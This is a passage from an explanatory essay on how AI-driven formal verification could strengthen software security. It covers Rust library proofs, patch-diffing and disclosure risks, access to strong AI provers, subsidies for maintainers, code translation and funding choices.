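Automation helped with a similar problem in Rust's standard library. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, volunteers wrote *contracts*, which state what a function requires and guarantees, but by October 2025 progress had levelled off with only a small fraction of the library covered. Engineers at Amazon then built Autoharness, which finds every suitable function and sets up a check of it on all possible inputs. It works on a form of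 the code that the compiler produces, so nobody has to edit the library, and developers can rerun the tool after a change.

Suppose a thief is emptying gift cards, and the café has a repair but needs two more days to finish the proof. It should probably install the repair now and prove it afterwards, because waiting would let the thefts continue. Even a company committed to verification will therefore sometimes run unproved code when a repair is urgent.

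### What repairs and failed proofs give away

Publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw was, which makes everyone who hasn't updated easier to attack. Anyone who has both versions of the buffer program can use a solver to find a length that the old check accepts and the new one rejects. That length will be one of the eight values that cause an overflow. Attackers can also get these values from the theorem that reassured customers about the update, because it specifies the only lengths on which the two versions differ.

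The software industry tries to limit this by delaying publication of a flaw's details. By convention, researchers publish them 90 days after finding the flaw, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner. The median patching time is 43 days, so many organisations would still be running the old version when the details came out. The delay also does little to stop someone who can work out the flaw from the repair, and open-source developers usually make their repairs in public. Better provers would make it easier to find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a large program, where an update may contain hundreds of unrelated changes.

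Failed proofs can also help attackers. If a library's developers publish a list showing that their prover succeeded on 190 functions and failed on ten, an attacker would sensibly start with the ten. Least Authority's auditors use the same method for defence, starting from failed checks. They also look closely at whatever the formal model leaves out, such as code that handles network connections or converts data between formats.

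A failed proof may indicate a flaw in the program, but the prover may also have run out of time or the model may not match the program. Least Authority's auditors have to trace each failure back to the original code to find the cause. Developers can keep failures private until they have repaired any flaws behind them. But an attacker with a copy of the program and the same prover can generate the same failures, so secrecy helps only while defenders have a better prover.

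### Who gets strong provers first

The strongest provers are general-purpose AI models, so AI companies decide who gets them first. The early release of Mythos in April 2026 gave about 50 organisations a head start. Their repairs also protect everyone who uses their software. But a hospital or water company outside the group couldn't use the model to check its own programs, which nobody else is likely to check.

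The head start is temporary. Anthropic said in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos. Open-weight models, whose makers can't monitor how people use them, trail the best closed models by some months. Schneier expects monitoring by AI companies to matter less as powerful models become easier to run privately.

Suppose an open-weight model catches up after eight months. If repairs and installation take two months, defenders have six months to find the flaws. That may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but not for the open-source projects that had repaired 12% of their reported flaws by November, or for a camera that never updates.

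Volunteers also have to pay for computing. Anthropic offers up to 10,000 open-source maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription. Maintainers qualify if, for example, their software has at least 200,000 downloads a month or 100 other packages depend on it. *Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar six-month offer from OpenAI and puts the March price of each company's subscription at $200 a month, so each gift was worth about $1,200. Verifying OpenSSL, by comparison, is projected to cost $220,000.

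When the six months end, anyone who wasn't already a paying customer returns to the limited free plan, according to FOSS Force, which calls the offer partly a marketing tool. The proofs will still need maintaining after that. Hardware can be a problem too. The libshrincs developer's computer had 64 gigabytes of memory, far more than most people own, but could often run the proof assistant for only one AI agent at a time. Attackers also have to pay for computing, but they can recover the cost by stealing, while a volunteer who proves a library secure usually earns nothing.

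### Proving shared libraries first

Many people favour starting with code that many programs share, because one proof can protect millions of users. Anthropic and Theorem did this with their 123 libraries. The Beneficial AI Foundation is working on Lean proofs for curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library in Rust. Slides by Tegmark show one of the project's theorems, about a function on numbers too large for the processor to handle in one piece. The code stores each number in five parts and is written for speed, so it is hard to check by eye. The theorem is that the function gives the right answer and keeps every part of that answer within its allowed range.

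*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines of code, such as the compression library zlib (55,000), libcurl (149,000) and the database SQLite (156,000). Claude has since proved that the Linux kernel's own zlib code follows the official standard. The paper also recommends that funders have a definite plan for getting people to use the verified version. Otherwise they could end up paying for verified software that few people use, as happened with miTLS.

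### Translating old code

Another proposal is to rewrite old programs in safer languages. Memory errors account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities, and ordinary Rust code prevents most of these errors without a separate proof for each program. In 2024 DARPA announced a programme called TRACTOR to automate translation from C to Rust.

Translation could also bring COBOL programs into a language with good verification tools. But proving that the new program behaves like the old one requires a model of the old language, which COBOL lacks. Testing could replace the proof, as it did when Claude's Python interpreter had to match CPython. Cautious organisations may still refuse to replace a program that has worked for 40 years, especially if nobody remembers everything it does. Translation therefore seems better suited to C libraries with active maintainers and plenty of tests.

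### Paying for the work

Everyone would benefit from a verified OpenSSL, but its maintainers would bear most of the cost, which is the usual argument for public or charitable funding. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* says that the OpenAI Foundation will commit up to billions of dollars to making society more resilient to AI, and that verification is one possible use of the money. It describes two options for funders, a risky attempt to improve AI enough to verify programs of more than a million lines and a safer effort to verify smaller programs with existing tools.

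A foundation of that size could afford the $134 million projected for proofs about most of the Nix collection. Spending it only on computing could produce millions of lines of proof about software that nobody installs, or about specifications that miss what users need. Funders would probably do better to pay for people as well, including maintainers' time and engineers who work inside hospitals, banks and power companies. There are too few verification experts to help all such institutions worldwide. Many of the most experienced have jobs they won't leave, and some distrust AI. Training more people takes time, so even a generous programme may come too late for the first wave of attacks.

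Funders' choice of tools also matters. Programmers designed many of today's verification tools when proofs took a lot of work, so the tools handle only properties that a solver can check automatically. If AI can easily produce difficult proofs, tools that can express more ambitious theorems may be a better investment. Funders could also offer rewards for finding soundness bugs in proof assistants, since one bug can undermine proofs about many programs.

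Galois, which works in formal verification, proposes measuring how well AI writes proofs, improving the tools and then applying them to the most critical systems. It calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need", which is too strong for software that keeps changing.

In DARPA's HACMS programme, a team with physical access to an autonomous aircraft could not defeat its formally verified software, according to Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*. Atlas, a nonprofit that promotes verification, believes AI could make such methods widespread in years instead of decades. But the HACMS demonstration has not led to wide adoption so far. The programme ended in the 2010s, and seL4, the verified kernel it used, still runs mainly in a few safety-critical products.

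Schneier proposes changing the rules so that owners can repair the software on devices whose makers no longer issue repairs. Software licences generally leave security updates to the vendor, so an owner may have no right to use AI to repair a program, even if the AI could do it. The change would allow the café to repair its card readers after their manufacturer went out of business. Lawmakers would then have to decide who pays if the café's repair causes the readers to charge customers twice.
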